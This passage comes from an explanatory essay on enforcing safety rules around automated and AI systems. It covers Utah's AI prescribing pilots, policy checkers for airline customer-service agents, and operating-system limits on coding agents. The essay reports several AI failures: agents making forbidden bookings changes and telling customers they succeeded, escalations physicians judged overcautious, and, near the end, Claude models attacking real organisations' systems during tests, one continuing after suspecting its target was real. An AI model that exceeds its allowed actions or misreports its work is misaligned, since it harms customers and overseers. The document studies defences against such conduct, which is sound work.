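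A learned model would not necessarily have been a better choice for MCAS. It could have received the same faulty reading, and engineers would have found the model harder to verify. A simple rule can compare two sensor readings, and Boeing could have included one from the start.

### When a system can safely stop

The Cruise car could safely have stayed where it was, which required almost no information. It had already stopped on a city street, and remote staff could have looked through its cameras within seconds. A rule to stay stopped after a collision until someone has checked would have worked even though the software had misjudged the impact and the map was wrong.

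Stopping on a road is not always safe. A car that stops on a railway crossing or in a fast motorway lane may cause a collision. According to Exponent's analysis, a Cruise car that malfunctioned might pull over, slow down while steering away from an intersection, or stop in its lane, depending on how well it could still drive. This choice is harder after a collision, because moving the car out of traffic may injure someone beside or underneath it.

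An aircraft in flight cannot stop and wait for help. The FAA therefore requires "continued safe flight and landing" after a failure, so someone or something must keep controlling the aircraft. An automatic function can safely shut off only if the aircraft remains controllable without it. MCAS meets this condition, and so does Auto GCAS, which stays off when a subsystem it needs has failed.

If the aircraft cannot fly safely without the function, designers have to keep it working after a sensor fails. With two sensors, the system can detect a disagreement, but it usually needs a third to identify the faulty one by majority vote.

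## Prescribing drugs from a short approved list

A prescribing system has a better fallback than an aircraft in flight because it can hand the patient to a doctor. Utah relies on this fallback in pilot programs that let AI renew common medications and, since October 2026, issue new prescriptions for acne. The AI can order only drugs on a permitted list, and physicians review fewer of its decisions as evidence builds up. A simple program can enforce the list, but it cannot determine whether a listed drug is right for the patient.

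### The two pilots

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily relax state rules for one company if the agency that regulates the field approves. Doctronic's chatbot began renewing prescriptions under such an arrangement in January 2026. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) covers about 190 drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The chatbot can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it cannot start a drug or change a dose.

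Under the original terms, a physician had to approve every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reached a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians would review renewals after they reached the pharmacy, and from then on they would review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month. The state later made the first step stricter. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now needs 250 filled prescriptions before it can advance, so a good record with blood pressure pills no longer justifies lighter review of antidepressants.

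The AI has a harder job in the acne pilot. Nolla Health's app diagnoses acne from photographs of the face and the patient's answers, then chooses a topical treatment. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it goes out. For the next 500, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them daily. After that, physicians review a weekly sample.

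The state's own description differs, requiring two physicians to approve each prescription independently in the first stage, followed by weekly reviews and then a monthly audit of at least 10 percent. Before the AI can issue prescriptions without prior approval, physicians must have agreed with it at least 95 percent of the time, and it must not have missed any case that the rules exclude.

### One patient's renewal

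Maria, an invented patient, is 38 and takes lisinopril for high blood pressure. She asks Doctronic's system for another 90 days' supply. An outside service verifies her identity, and she photographs her pill bottle so the system can read the label. The system then looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a network that carries pharmacy records. Maria answers questions about her condition, side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent tests, and the system either renews the prescription or refers her to a physician.

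Several things could be wrong with her request:

| Possible problem | What could catch it |
|---|---|
| The bottle belongs to her sister | Comparing the name on the label with her verified identity |
| She asks for a drug that is not on the list | Looking it up in the list |
| Her doctor has recently changed the dose | Comparing the label with the latest pharmacy record |
| She has started spironolactone, which can raise potassium to dangerous levels when taken with lisinopril | A table of known interactions, if a pharmacy record or Maria mentions the new drug |
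| She once had a serious reaction to a similar drug | An allergy rule, if someone recorded the reaction or she reports it |
| Her doctor told her to stop taking lisinopril but did not cancel the prescription | Her own account or the doctor's notes |
| She is pregnant, and lisinopril can harm a fetus | A rule against renewal in pregnancy, if she knows and says so |
| Her blood pressure has crept up and she needs different treatment | A recent measurement and a clinician's judgment |

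A small program could do the first three checks, although software still has to read the label correctly. It could also apply the rules on interactions, allergies and pregnancy, but only to the facts it has. The rule "Do not renew lisinopril for a pregnant patient" is exact, but it doesn't protect Maria if she does not know she is pregnant. No simple rule covers the last problem. Doctronic's *Utah Becomes the First State to Let AI Handle Prescription Refills* acknowledges doctors' concern that an algorithm might miss gradually rising blood pressure.

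The doctor's full record would fill many of these gaps. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered requiring Doctronic to obtain that record or arrange a free video appointment before renewing a prescription. It recommended only that the company encourage patients to accept one of these options, partly because a requirement would shut out people without a regular doctor, who by one estimate make up 22 percent of adults in Utah. The Office also pointed out that pharmacists in most states can already give emergency refills based on pharmacy records alone. But it conceded that a pharmacist talks to the patient in person, and that missing information matters most when treating long-term illness, as Doctronic does.

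The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* assigns some checks that a simple program could do, the interaction and allergy reviews, to the same AI system that interviews the patient. A separate program with a table of interactions would be easier to verify and would keep working if a patient talked the chatbot into a mistake. This is a realistic concern because, according to the agreement, outside testers found potential weaknesses when they deliberately tried to misuse the system. The Office considers harm to typical users unlikely and notes that hard stops prevent the system from dispensing controlled substances.

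### Why clinicians dismiss drug warnings

Hospitals and clinics have used rule-based drug checks for decades, usually as warnings that a clinician can override. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006), a review, found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 percent of safety alerts.

A drug alert may be correct even when a clinician overrides it. In *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (2014), Nanji, Slight and colleagues examined about 157,000 alerts. Clinicians overrode 53 percent of them, and the researchers judged only about half of those overrides appropriate.

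Clinicians overrode allergy warnings and warnings about patients with poor kidney function at almost the same rate, although the allergy warnings were usually wrong and the kidney warnings were usually right. They overrode 77 percent of allergy warnings, and 92 percent of those overrides were appropriate. They overrode 78 percent of kidney warnings, but only 12 percent of those overrides were appropriate. Clinicians therefore wrongly dismissed about 69 of every 100 kidney warnings, compared with about 6 of every 100 allergy warnings.

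A likely reason is that people who see frequent false alarms learn to click through every warning. Many entries in allergy records describe ordinary side effects, so a program can apply an allergy rule perfectly and still issue a needless warning. Improving the records would prevent more of these false alarms than improving the program. Real hazards are also rare, which increases the share of warnings that are false, as the earlier base-rate example showed.

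An automated system can block a renewal instead of showing a warning that someone could dismiss. False alarms then create extra work for physicians and delays for patients. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results from the first five months, when physicians still reviewed everything. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and escalated the rest. Physicians considered 31 percent of the escalations overly cautious, which is about 87 false alarms among 280 escalations per 1,000 requests. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could tune the system to approve more. This would reduce false alarms but could also let more unsuitable renewals through.

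The physicians agreed with 91 percent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the others. After a second physician reviewed those, at least one of the two had found the renewal appropriate in 97 percent of all cases. The 97 percent figure is lenient because Doctronic sought a second opinion only when the first physician had doubts, so the second review could only raise the approval rate.

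Both figures also measure agreement based on the information the AI had gathered. If Maria did not mention a pregnancy, the AI and both physicians could agree on the renewal and all be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby's extra term, C, represents this kind of shared problem. The reviewing physicians also worked for Doctronic, although the state has begun an independent review.

### How a short list limits harm

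When nobody can verify the AI's judgment, a list can still limit the damage from a bad choice. Let A be the set of prescriptions the system may issue, S the set of medical situations its patients might be in, and H(a, s) the harm that prescription a does in situation s. However badly the AI chooses, the harm from one prescription cannot exceed:

the largest value of H(a, s) for any a in A and any s in S

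Removing the most dangerous drugs from A lowers this limit, and a program can enforce the removal without medical knowledge. Excluding vulnerable patients from S can lower it too, but only if the system reliably identifies them.

Nolla's AI can prescribe mild skin treatments such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It cannot prescribe any pills, including isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. An AI that picked at random from this list would treat patients poorly, but it would be much more likely to irritate their skin than to seriously injure them. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of its system's recommendations. Because the listed drugs are so mild, this agreement rate matters more for whether the treatment works than for whether it harms patients.

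The rules also exclude anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. Acne counts as severe if it scores above 3.5 on a standard scale, and any program can check whether a score is above 3.5. But the AI works out the score, so if it mistakes severe acne for mild acne, the rule won't exclude the patient.

Doctronic's list is much longer and has a higher limit. It includes apixaban and rivaroxaban, which prevent blood clots but can cause fatal bleeding. The renewal rule narrows the choice by allowing each patient only drugs that a clinician has already prescribed for them, at the same dose. This protects Maria from being given a new drug, but it doesn't protect her if a drug she was already prescribed has become dangerous for her.

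The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy argued in its May 2026 memorandum that the list already excluded the drugs for which a full medical record would matter most, including those that need routine laboratory monitoring. But in the same memorandum, the office described kidney tests as relevant to metformin and liver tests as relevant to statins, and both are on the list. It also proposed requiring a recent blood test for chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, and both screening questions and current laboratory results for the drugs that prevent clots. The state has since removed two drugs from the list: flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that the office singled out in the memorandum, and butalbital, a sedative used in headache pills.

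A list also cannot limit the harm from a missed diagnosis. A spot that looks like a pimple but does not heal can be skin cancer, and sudden acne in an adult can be a sign of a hormonal disorder. Prescribing a harmless cream for either could delay the diagnosis by months. Renewals carry a similar risk. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) warned that patients who keep refilling prescriptions without assessment may stay on outdated treatment "for months or years".

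Refusing a prescription can also do harm. A patient who runs out of a drug that prevents clots may have a stroke, so referral to a physician is a safe fallback only if the physician acts before the pills run out. The state cites an estimate linking about 125,000 American deaths a year to patients not taking their medication as prescribed. Easier renewals could prevent only some of these deaths, since people also stop taking drugs because of cost or side effects. Doctronic's other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, attributes about 30 percent of the problem to difficulty getting prescriptions.

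### What a weekly sample can detect

In April 2026, 11 of the Medical Licensing Board's 14 members asked the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot. They argued that every refill requires clinical reassessment, and complained that they had learned of the pilot only after it went live. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that none of the five AI specialists overseeing the pilot was a doctor. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (Utah Division of Professional Licensing, 2026), the state replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that a physician was still checking every renewal. The physician check answers the Board only for the first phase, because in the last phase most renewals would reach patients without a physician ever looking at them.

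Suppose an AI issues 200 prescriptions a week, 1 in 1,000 of them contains a dangerous error, and physicians review a random 10 percent. Over a year the AI issues 10,400 prescriptions, about 10 of them dangerous, and physicians review 1,040. The chance that they find at least one dangerous error is:

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁴⁰ ≈ 65 percent

A full year of sampling therefore has a 35 percent chance of finding nothing, assuming the reviewers recognise every error they come across. If they recognise only half, the chance rises to 59 percent.

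Reviewing every case in the earlier stages does not rule out such errors either. If physicians found no dangerous errors among 500 prescriptions, they could be 95 percent confident only that the rate was below about 1 in 167. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, they would find none in 61 percent of such reviews.

Sampling works much better for common errors. If a software update caused the AI to make a mistake in 1 of every 10 prescriptions, a weekly sample of 20 would have an 88 percent chance of including at least one mistake in the first week. A monthly audit of the same share of prescriptions would be as thorough, but the faulty version could run for weeks before anyone noticed. In either case, patients would already have their prescriptions, so sampling mainly protects later patients.

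In addition to reviewing samples, the state requires severe adverse events in the acne pilot to be reported to regulators within 24 hours, after which physicians go back to approving every prescription. This rule should catch a violent allergic reaction, which patients and doctors are likely to connect with a new cream. It is much less likely to catch a skin cancer that another doctor finds a year later. To detect those cases, the state would have to follow up with patients or compare the AI's decisions with their later medical records.

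## Enforcing written policy on customer-service agents

An airline's booking system holds most of the facts its cancellation policy depends on, such as the fare, the time of booking and whether the customer has flown any part of the trip. A checker can look these up, whereas Utah's prescribing systems often rely on what the patient reports. Much of a customer-service policy can therefore be written as state-decidable rules. In the studies so far, enforcing such rules has been easier than writing rules that match the policy.

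### One cancellation request

A language model only produces text. To change a booking, it writes a tool call, which is a structured request that names a function and supplies its inputs. For example, it might name the function "cancel reservation" and supply a reservation number. Ordinary software runs the function and returns the result to the model. A model connected to tools is called an agent. The company includes its policy in the agent's instructions.

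Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel a trip and says she booked it this morning. The airline uses the policy from τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, which permits a cancellation only if:

no flight in the booking has departed, AND

(she booked within the past 24 hours, OR the airline cancelled the flight, OR it is a business-class booking, OR she has insurance that covers her reason)

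The agent retrieves the booking at 3 p.m. on 15 May.

| Condition | Booking record | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| No flight has departed | First flight leaves on 20 May | Yes |
| Booked within 24 hours | Booked at 1 p.m. on 12 May, 74 hours ago | No |
| Airline cancelled the flight | Flight on schedule | No |
| Business class | Economy | No |
| Insurance covers the reason | No insurance | No |

The agent should refuse, but it may take the customer's word for the booking time and call the cancellation tool anyway. In the benchmark, this tool confirms that the reservation exists and then cancels it without applying the policy. It returns no error, so the agent tells the customer that the trip is cancelled, and neither has any sign that something went wrong.

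A checker intercepts the call before it reaches the tool. It reads the same record, calculates that 74 hours have passed, finds no other ground for cancelling and rejects the call. The agent receives the reason in place of the tool's result, and can explain it to the customer or transfer her to a person. The booking is unchanged, so even a mistaken refusal usually only delays her.

The insurance condition is harder to check. If the customer had insurance, her eligibility would depend on her reason for cancelling, which the database does not record. A checker can test whether the reason she gives is covered, but not whether it is true.

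### Four rules for an airline agent

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested checkers of this kind on the benchmark's 50 airline tasks. A second language model plays the customer, and the benchmark scores each attempt mainly by whether the database ends up in the correct state. They first ran GPT-4o mini, a small, inexpensive model, without a checker. In 78 percent of the failures, the database ended up wrong even though no tool had reported an error.

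They then wrote four rules as short programs:

- Cancel a reservation only if it meets the policy's conditions.
- Change the baggage on a booking only if the price is right and no bags are removed.
- Never change the number of passengers.
- Never change a record that the agent has not read during the conversation.

With these rules, the agent's success rate rose from 29.6 to 42.0 percent. A replication with new random seeds and three times as many attempts gave almost the same improvement, from 30.8 to 43.1 percent. Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks in which a rule blocked something, where success rose from 13.8 to 33.1 percent. The agent also became more consistent, completing 26 percent of tasks in all five attempts, up from 8 percent.

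The replication reused the 50 tasks on which Reddy and colleagues first tested the rules, so it does not show how well the rules would handle unfamiliar requests. Reddy and colleagues also did not test whether emphasising the rules in the agent's instructions would have helped as much. Better instructions are unlikely to help when a customer misleads the agent about the facts. In one task, the customer gives a false booking time to get a cancellation. Agents with the checker handled this correctly in all 16 attempts, while agents without it succeeded at most once in 16.

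With GPT-5.2, a newer and much stronger model, the same rules raised success from 61.2 to 71.6 percent. The rules blocked at least one action in 43 of 250 attempts, which suggests that better models still propose forbidden changes. But nobody has replicated the improvement in success, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points, so the true benefit could be very small.

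Blocking a bad action does not guarantee that the agent will find a good one. In one task, the same rule repeatedly blocked GPT-4o mini, which failed all five attempts.

The rules also help only where the tools do not already enforce the policy. Many of the benchmark's retail tools do, and on eight retail tasks, success fell from 62.5 to 57.8 percent when rules were added. The drop could be chance, although much of it came from a bug in one rule that blocked requests the agent had corrected. A company that controls its own tools can often build the rule into the tool instead of using a separate checker.

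### One precise rule and one poor one

Reddy and colleagues compared every blocked action with the benchmark's correct solution. The cancellation rule blocked 161 actions, none of which were in the correct solution, for a precision of 100 percent. The baggage rule blocked 42 actions, but 40 of them were in the correct solution, for a precision of only 5 percent. Both rules were small, predictable programs based on the same policy. The cancellation rule was the only one whose removal lowered the agent's success rate.

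The 161 correct blocks came from repeated attempts at a limited set of tasks, so they are weaker evidence than correct blocks on 161 different requests would be. Precision measures only false alarms, so a rule can have perfect precision and still miss most of the forbidden actions.

If a rule's code crashes, the system records the error and lets the agent's action through. Reddy and colleagues chose this so that bugs in the checker would not block legitimate actions. This makes sense in an experiment, but it means the guarantee holds only while the checker is working. Crashes are most likely on unusual records, such as those missing a booking time, and the agent may be more likely to make mistakes on them too. For cancellations and refunds, blocking the action and passing the request to a person would usually be safer. Blocking could do more harm if the customer needed a new flight within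 the hour.

### Compiling policy into rules

Writing rules by hand and updating them whenever the policy changes takes time. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a system that drafts them automatically. A language model reads the policy five times and proposes rules. It can use only conditions that programmers have already written, such as "the cabin is basic economy", and it chooses which tools each rule applies to. An ordinary program then tests the proposed rules against the descriptions of the company's tools, repairs or discards defective rules, and keeps rules that appear in most of the five readings. The finished rules run without a language model.

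The model produced 79 draft rules from the airline policy and 53 from the retail policy. The program found structural defects in 37 percent of the airline drafts and 13 percent of the retail drafts.

| Defect in the draft rule | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the tool needed to satisfy the rule | 0 | 4 |
| Requires the customer's confirmation just to look something up | 5 | 0 |
| Tests information that the tool does not receive | 8 | 1 |
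| Sets a condition that no available tool can satisfy | 5 | 0 |
| Applies to every tool, with no way to narrow it down | 11 | 2 |

The first defect could have disabled the whole retail service. The policy requires the agent to authenticate customers by looking them up with an email address, or with a name and zip code. One draft of the rule blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two lookup tools the agent needed for authentication. The program repaired the rule by exempting those two tools.

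After the program merged duplicates, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained. When Yu and colleagues switched off all the checks in a separate trial, 8 of the 14 resulting airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not work.

These checks detect rules that cannot function, but a rule can function and still be wrong. A telecom policy told agents to confirm that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The system turned this into a ban on sending payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time an agent should send one. The rule passed every structural check. Yu and colleagues detected the problem by replaying recorded conversations from an agent without a checker. In the successful conversations, the rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests.

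### Fewer violations

Yu and colleagues measured violations with a separate set of handwritten rules, because a checker scored by its own rules would look nearly perfect. The agent was Gemma 4 26B, a mid-sized open model.

| | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that broke policy, without the checker | 234 of 353 (66.3%) | 188 of 611 (30.8%) |
| Changes that broke policy, with the checker | 3 of 116 (2.6%) | 40 of 582 (6.9%) |

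The airline agent made only a third as many changes with the checker, which refused 226 attempts. The agent still completed 47.6 percent of tasks, up from 39.2 percent, though the difference could be due to chance. The retail agent made nearly as many changes as before, so its lower violation rate did not come from doing less. Its success rate barely changed.

Most of the refusals enforced one requirement, that the agent "obtain explicit user confirmation (yes) to proceed" before making a change. Yu and colleagues interpret this as a fresh "yes" for every change. If one "yes" can cover several changes the agent announced together, the violation rates without the checker are much lower, at 36.8 percent for airline and 13.6 percent for retail. The checker still reduces them to 2.6 and 5.3 percent.

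They also built a checker in which a language model reads the whole conversation before each change. The airline agent completed about the same share of tasks with either checker. The language-model version needed 347 extra model calls over 250 conversations and lengthened the average conversation from 21 to 37 seconds, while the compiled rules took about 3 microseconds per decision. The language-model checker's performance also depended on the quality of the model. With a locally run model as the checker, the agent succeeded in all five attempts on only 16 percent of tasks, compared with 32 percent under the compiled rules. For the rules in this benchmark, using a language model as the checker added model calls and time without a clear improvement.

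### Why another study found no effect

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) ran 2,160 conversations on the same benchmark and found that adding gates had no statistically significant effect. Without gates, agents in 19.3 percent of airline conversations and 0.8 percent of retail ones made a change when they should have made none.

The gates in this study used a language model rather than database rules. The model read a shortened version of the conversation and judged whether the proposed change was justified. In one setup, the system only recorded the model's objections. In another, the agent could revise its proposal twice, after which the last version went ahead even if the model still objected. Only the third setup could block a change.

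Shortening the conversation removed facts that the gate needed. In one retail case, the agent proposed a legitimate change to a pending order. The order's status appeared at character 950 of the tool's reply, but the gate received only the first 800 characters of each message. The gate rejected the change five times because it could not confirm that the order was pending, and the conversation ended without the change. In another case, the shortened version left out the messages where the agent authenticated the customer. Im did not measure how much of the overall result this defect explains, but 59 percent of retail tool replies exceeded the limit, compared with 28 percent of airline tool replies.

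A database rule would have read the order's status directly, however long the conversation was.

The studies also differed in which changes they counted. Im counted only changes made when the agent should have made none, while Yu and colleagues also counted permitted changes made without a fresh confirmation. In retail, the changes Im counted were so rare that the gates had almost none to prevent, but the gates could still block legitimate changes by mistake.

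The gates may still have had some effect, although the study found no significant one. With the smaller of the two airline agents, 11 matched attempts had a forbidden change only without the gates, and 4 had one only with them. That difference could be chance, or a real benefit that the experiment was too small to confirm. The study is good evidence that a gate with poor information can fail, but weak evidence against rules that read the database.

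### Evaluators that disagree

Im also compared several ways of scoring the same conversations. When a language model scored each transcript twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2 percent of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark's scoring only 56.2 percent of the time. It passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that the benchmark failed.

Im and a second reviewer checked a sample of 120 conversations and found 11 with a forbidden change. The language-model judge passed all 11, and a stronger model passed 6. When the stronger model also received the policy, it caught all 11 but failed 40 of the 55 conversations that the reviewers considered entirely correct.

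A very simple program, which compared whether the task called for a change with whether the agent had made one, also caught all 11. It needs the right answer in advance, so it can be used to grade a benchmark but not to check agents in a live service. It also missed 29 of the 53 conversations in which the reviewers thought the agent had made the wrong decision about a change, mostly because the agent had made an expected change with the wrong details or at the wrong time.

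A company that relies on a language-model judge could therefore conclude that its agent rarely breaks policy and that a working checker makes no difference. Human reviewers would not fully solve this problem. The two reviewers initially agreed on whether the agent had followed the policy in only 65 percent of conversations, and in 74 percent after they settled on a narrower definition. When careful readers disagree about what a policy requires, someone has to choose an interpretation before a programmer can write an exact rule.

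### When the rule misstates the policy

The airline policy includes the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified," but a separate clause allows customers with these tickets to change cabin if they keep the same flights. The agent uses one tool for both kinds of change, and the rule that Yu and colleagues compiled blocks that tool for every basic-economy booking. The rule therefore prevents the forbidden flight changes, but it also prevents cabin changes that the policy allows.

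Their handwritten rules contained the same mistake. When they used those rules to review 228 of the compiled rules' refusals, every refusal was marked correct. As with Knight and Leveson's separately written programs, agreement between two versions was weak evidence that either was right. Yu and colleagues found the error only when they checked individual refusals against the full policy and the conversations.

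The FORGE system in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) avoids this error. Its rule blocks a change to a basic-economy booking only if the flights themselves would change. Both the faulty rule and this one are state-decidable, and the correct one needs just one more comparison.

FORGE uses rules written in Datalog, a logic language in which a conclusion follows when all of its listed conditions hold. People can write the rules directly or have a language model translate them from the policy. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that the translation has no formal guarantee, so they recommend checking, before anyone uses the rules, that every requirement in the policy has at least one rule (coverage) and that the policy's text justifies each rule (faithfulness). Software can also search the rules for contradictions and redundancies.

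These checks are useful, but they depend on how carefully someone reads the policy. A reviewer who compared the faulty basic-economy rule only with the sentence it came from would judge it faithful. The policy also limits agents to one tool call at a time. A program could enforce this limit by counting calls, but FORGE's rules leave it out. Agents made several calls at once in about a third of the airline turns with tool calls.

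FORGE guarantees that any action its rules forbid will not run, provided that every relevant action passes through the checker and the checker receives accurate facts. Such checkers can also stop some harmful actions that attackers trick an agent into proposing, because the checkers do not rely on the agent to recognise the trick.

Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE with three strong models from different companies. The average success rate rose from 74.7 to 81.5 percent on airline tasks and from 86.3 to 87.4 percent on retail tasks. One model's success rate on airline tasks fell from 82.5 to 81.0 percent.

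The two systems also implement the confirmation requirement differently. Yu and colleagues require a new "yes" for each change, while FORGE's airline rules accept a "yes" from anywhere earlier in the conversation, so a customer who agreed to change one booking could count as having agreed to cancel a different one. The stricter version prevents this but makes customers confirm again when a tool fails and the agent retries. The airline has to choose between them because the policy's wording is ambiguous.

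Even a perfect translation preserves any loopholes in the original policy. If the policy allows customers to cancel any booking that is in business class at the time of the request, a customer could pay for an upgrade and then cancel. A checker would correctly allow this, whether or not the airline intended it.

Rules that block too much can cancel out the benefit of stopping violations. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUIDE*, tested ToolGuard, a system that turns policies into code, on the airline tasks. The agent's success rate on requests it should refuse rose from 86.5 to 96.9 percent, but its success rate on permitted changes fell from 43.3 to 21.2 percent, and its overall success rate fell from 64.0 to 57.5 percent. A company that measured only the requests the agent should refuse would have considered the code an improvement.

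### Policies about the order of steps

A checker that runs only when the agent proposes a change cannot enforce steps the agent should take at other times. Kang and colleagues calculate that requirements about the order of steps make up 54 percent of the benchmark's telecom policy, but less than 5 percent of its airline and retail policies. A telecom agent may have to diagnose a fault, tell the customer which phone setting to adjust and then confirm that the adjustment worked. If it skips the diagnosis, it may never call a tool that would trigger the checker.

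Kang and colleagues therefore turned each policy into a flowchart. A language model tracks the agent's position in the flowchart and provides the next instruction. This raised the agent's success rate on telecom tasks from 38.4 to 86.6 percent. With a language-model checker that examined only proposed changes, the rate was 40.6 percent.

The flowchart system lacks the guarantee that exact rules provide. It intercepts the first unauthorised change after each customer message, but if the agent ignores the advice and immediately tries again, the change goes through. A company could use the flowchart to guide the conversation and still apply exact rules before any tool changes its database.

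## Limiting what coding agents can run and reach

A coding agent usually has a command line, which lets it run almost any program on the computer, whereas a customer-service agent can use only the tools its company gives it. Developers direct coding agents partly through instruction files that the agents read before starting work. A file might tell the agent to run the tests before saving its changes, leave customer data alone and explain its reasoning. Agents sometimes forget or misread such instructions, so developers would like a checker to enforce as many as possible.

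### Sorting the instructions developers write

In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected the instruction files of 64 popular software projects and divided them into 2,116 statements. Of these, 1,361 were policies, which required, forbade or set conditions on something the agent does. The rest described the project. AI systems sorted the statements, and people checked a sample of 100.

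| What a checker would need | Example | Share of policies |
|---|---|---|
| An understanding of meaning or style | "Always explain your reasoning before changes" | 17% |
| The contents of a file | "Prefer const over let" (two ways to declare a variable) | 38% |
| One system event, such as a command | "Never push to main directly" | 29% |
| A history of events | "Run the full test suite before committing" | 16% |

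A program could therefore observe what 83 percent of the policies are about. But only 26.4 percent of those 1,127 observable policies contain everything a checker needs. Another 64.2 percent depend on facts about the project, such as which command runs its tests. The remaining 9.4 percent depend on the current task, such as whether the user has approved an update.

About 300 policies, or 22 percent of all those in the study, are self-contained. Most of these concern the contents of files, which ordinary code-checking tools can already inspect. Based on the published percentages, only about 80 of the 607 policies about events are self-contained.

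Missing context is often a smaller obstacle than it appears from these figures. A project's test command rarely changes, so someone only has to look it up once. Policies that depend on the task are harder because the answer can change with every request. The percentages also weight every policy equally, so a ban on deleting customer data counts only as much as a preference about variables.

### Turning an instruction into a rule

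The instruction "Run the tests before committing" is less exact than it sounds. (Committing saves a set of changes to the project's history.) To enforce the instruction, a programmer has to decide which command runs the tests, whether they must pass, and whether an earlier run still counts after the agent edits the code again.

For a project written in the programming language Go, Zheng and colleagues give a rule that amounts to this:

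Stop the agent from committing unless the command "go test" has finished successfully since the last change to a Go file.

The checker only has to remember whether the tests have passed since the last change.

| What the agent does | Have the tests passed since the last change? | May it commit? |
|---|---|---|
| Edits a Go file | No | No |
| Runs the tests, and one fails | No | No |
| Fixes the bug, reruns the tests, and all pass | Yes | Yes |
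| Corrects a spelling mistake in a Go file | No | No |

The last refusal is arguably a false alarm, but it only requires another test run. The rule does not cover changes to files in other formats, even if they affect how the program runs. Any successful run of the test command satisfies it, including one that covers only part of the program, and it cannot assess the quality of the tests.

Zheng and colleagues had an AI agent write rules for all 607 policies about events, at about 3 cents each. Every rule compiled, but as with the airline policies, a rule that compiles can still misstate the policy.

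When the checker stops an action, it also gives the agent an explanation, such as "Run go test before committing." In an experiment with 114 recorded runs that broke a rule, agents went on to comply in 86 when the checker gave explanations, and in 27 when the same checker gave only a generic refusal.

### A checker covers only what passes through it

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, recommends enforcing security outside the model, as Bloomfield and Rushby do. Every action must pass through the checker, a condition the paper calls "complete mediation", and coding agents make it unusually hard to meet.

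Many checkers for agents examine tool calls. This works well for an airline agent whose tools are its only way to change a booking. But a coding agent can use one tool call to start a program that can then open files, start other programs and connect to the network without another tool call. A checker that examines only tool calls checks the request to start the program but not what the program does.

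ActPlane therefore puts its checker in the operating system, which handles programs' requests to open files, start other programs and make connections. Some of the 114 violations in the experiment happened directly through a tool call, and others happened indirectly, inside a program the agent had started. Checkers that inspect tool calls detected 34 to 40 percent of the violations, while ActPlane detected 77 percent. Nearly all of the difference came from the indirect violations.

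ActPlane also wrongly interfered with 18 of 76 runs that obeyed the rules, compared with 24 to 28 for the other checkers. Zheng and colleagues designed these runs to come close to breaking a rule, so everyday work would probably cause fewer false alarms. Most of the errors came from rules that were too broad.

Even a checker in the operating system misses some unsafe actions. In a second experiment, with 361 workplace tasks, an agent without a checker did something unsafe in 106. ActPlane stopped the unsafe action in 78 of these. In the other 28, the harm was in the content of a message or file, or happened inside a separate service whose internal operations ActPlane does not observe. ActPlane also intervened in 16 percent of the tasks that had been safe without it.

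The position paper examines eleven real attacks on AI agents. Three involved a failure of complete mediation, the principle that every access must be checked, and all eleven involved information reaching a place it should not have. In one attack, a coding agent's designers had required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown destinations, but had mistakenly exempted one such command.

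A list of forbidden routes misses a hazard whenever its author forgets a route. Designers can instead list the permitted routes and forbid all others. Forgetting a route then causes a false alarm, which someone will notice and fix.

### Tests that reached real computers

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests of their hacking abilities. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents. In the first three that the company disclosed, Claude's task was to break into a machine on a fictional network and find a hidden piece of information. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but it was actually online, which Anthropic attributes to a misunderstanding with the partner that built the tests.

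The models were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, as is standard in such tests. Once the isolation had failed, each model had to judge for itself whether a system it encountered was real, which is hard when the instructions describe every target as fictional. Even a correct judgment may not be enough to stop an attack. Open Magazine's *CLAUDE FOUND THE INTERNET* reports that one older model kept attacking after it suspected that its target was real.

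A checker can compare the address of each connection with a list of the machines in the exercise and refuse any connection to an unlisted address, without determining whether the system is real. This rule is state-decidable, and refusal is a safe fallback because a wrongly refused connection can at worst spoil a test.

Network limits also have to be configured correctly, and a configuration mistake caused these incidents. A second limit, set up separately, would have helped, as would a small program that tries to reach an outside address before each test and cancels the test if the connection succeeds.

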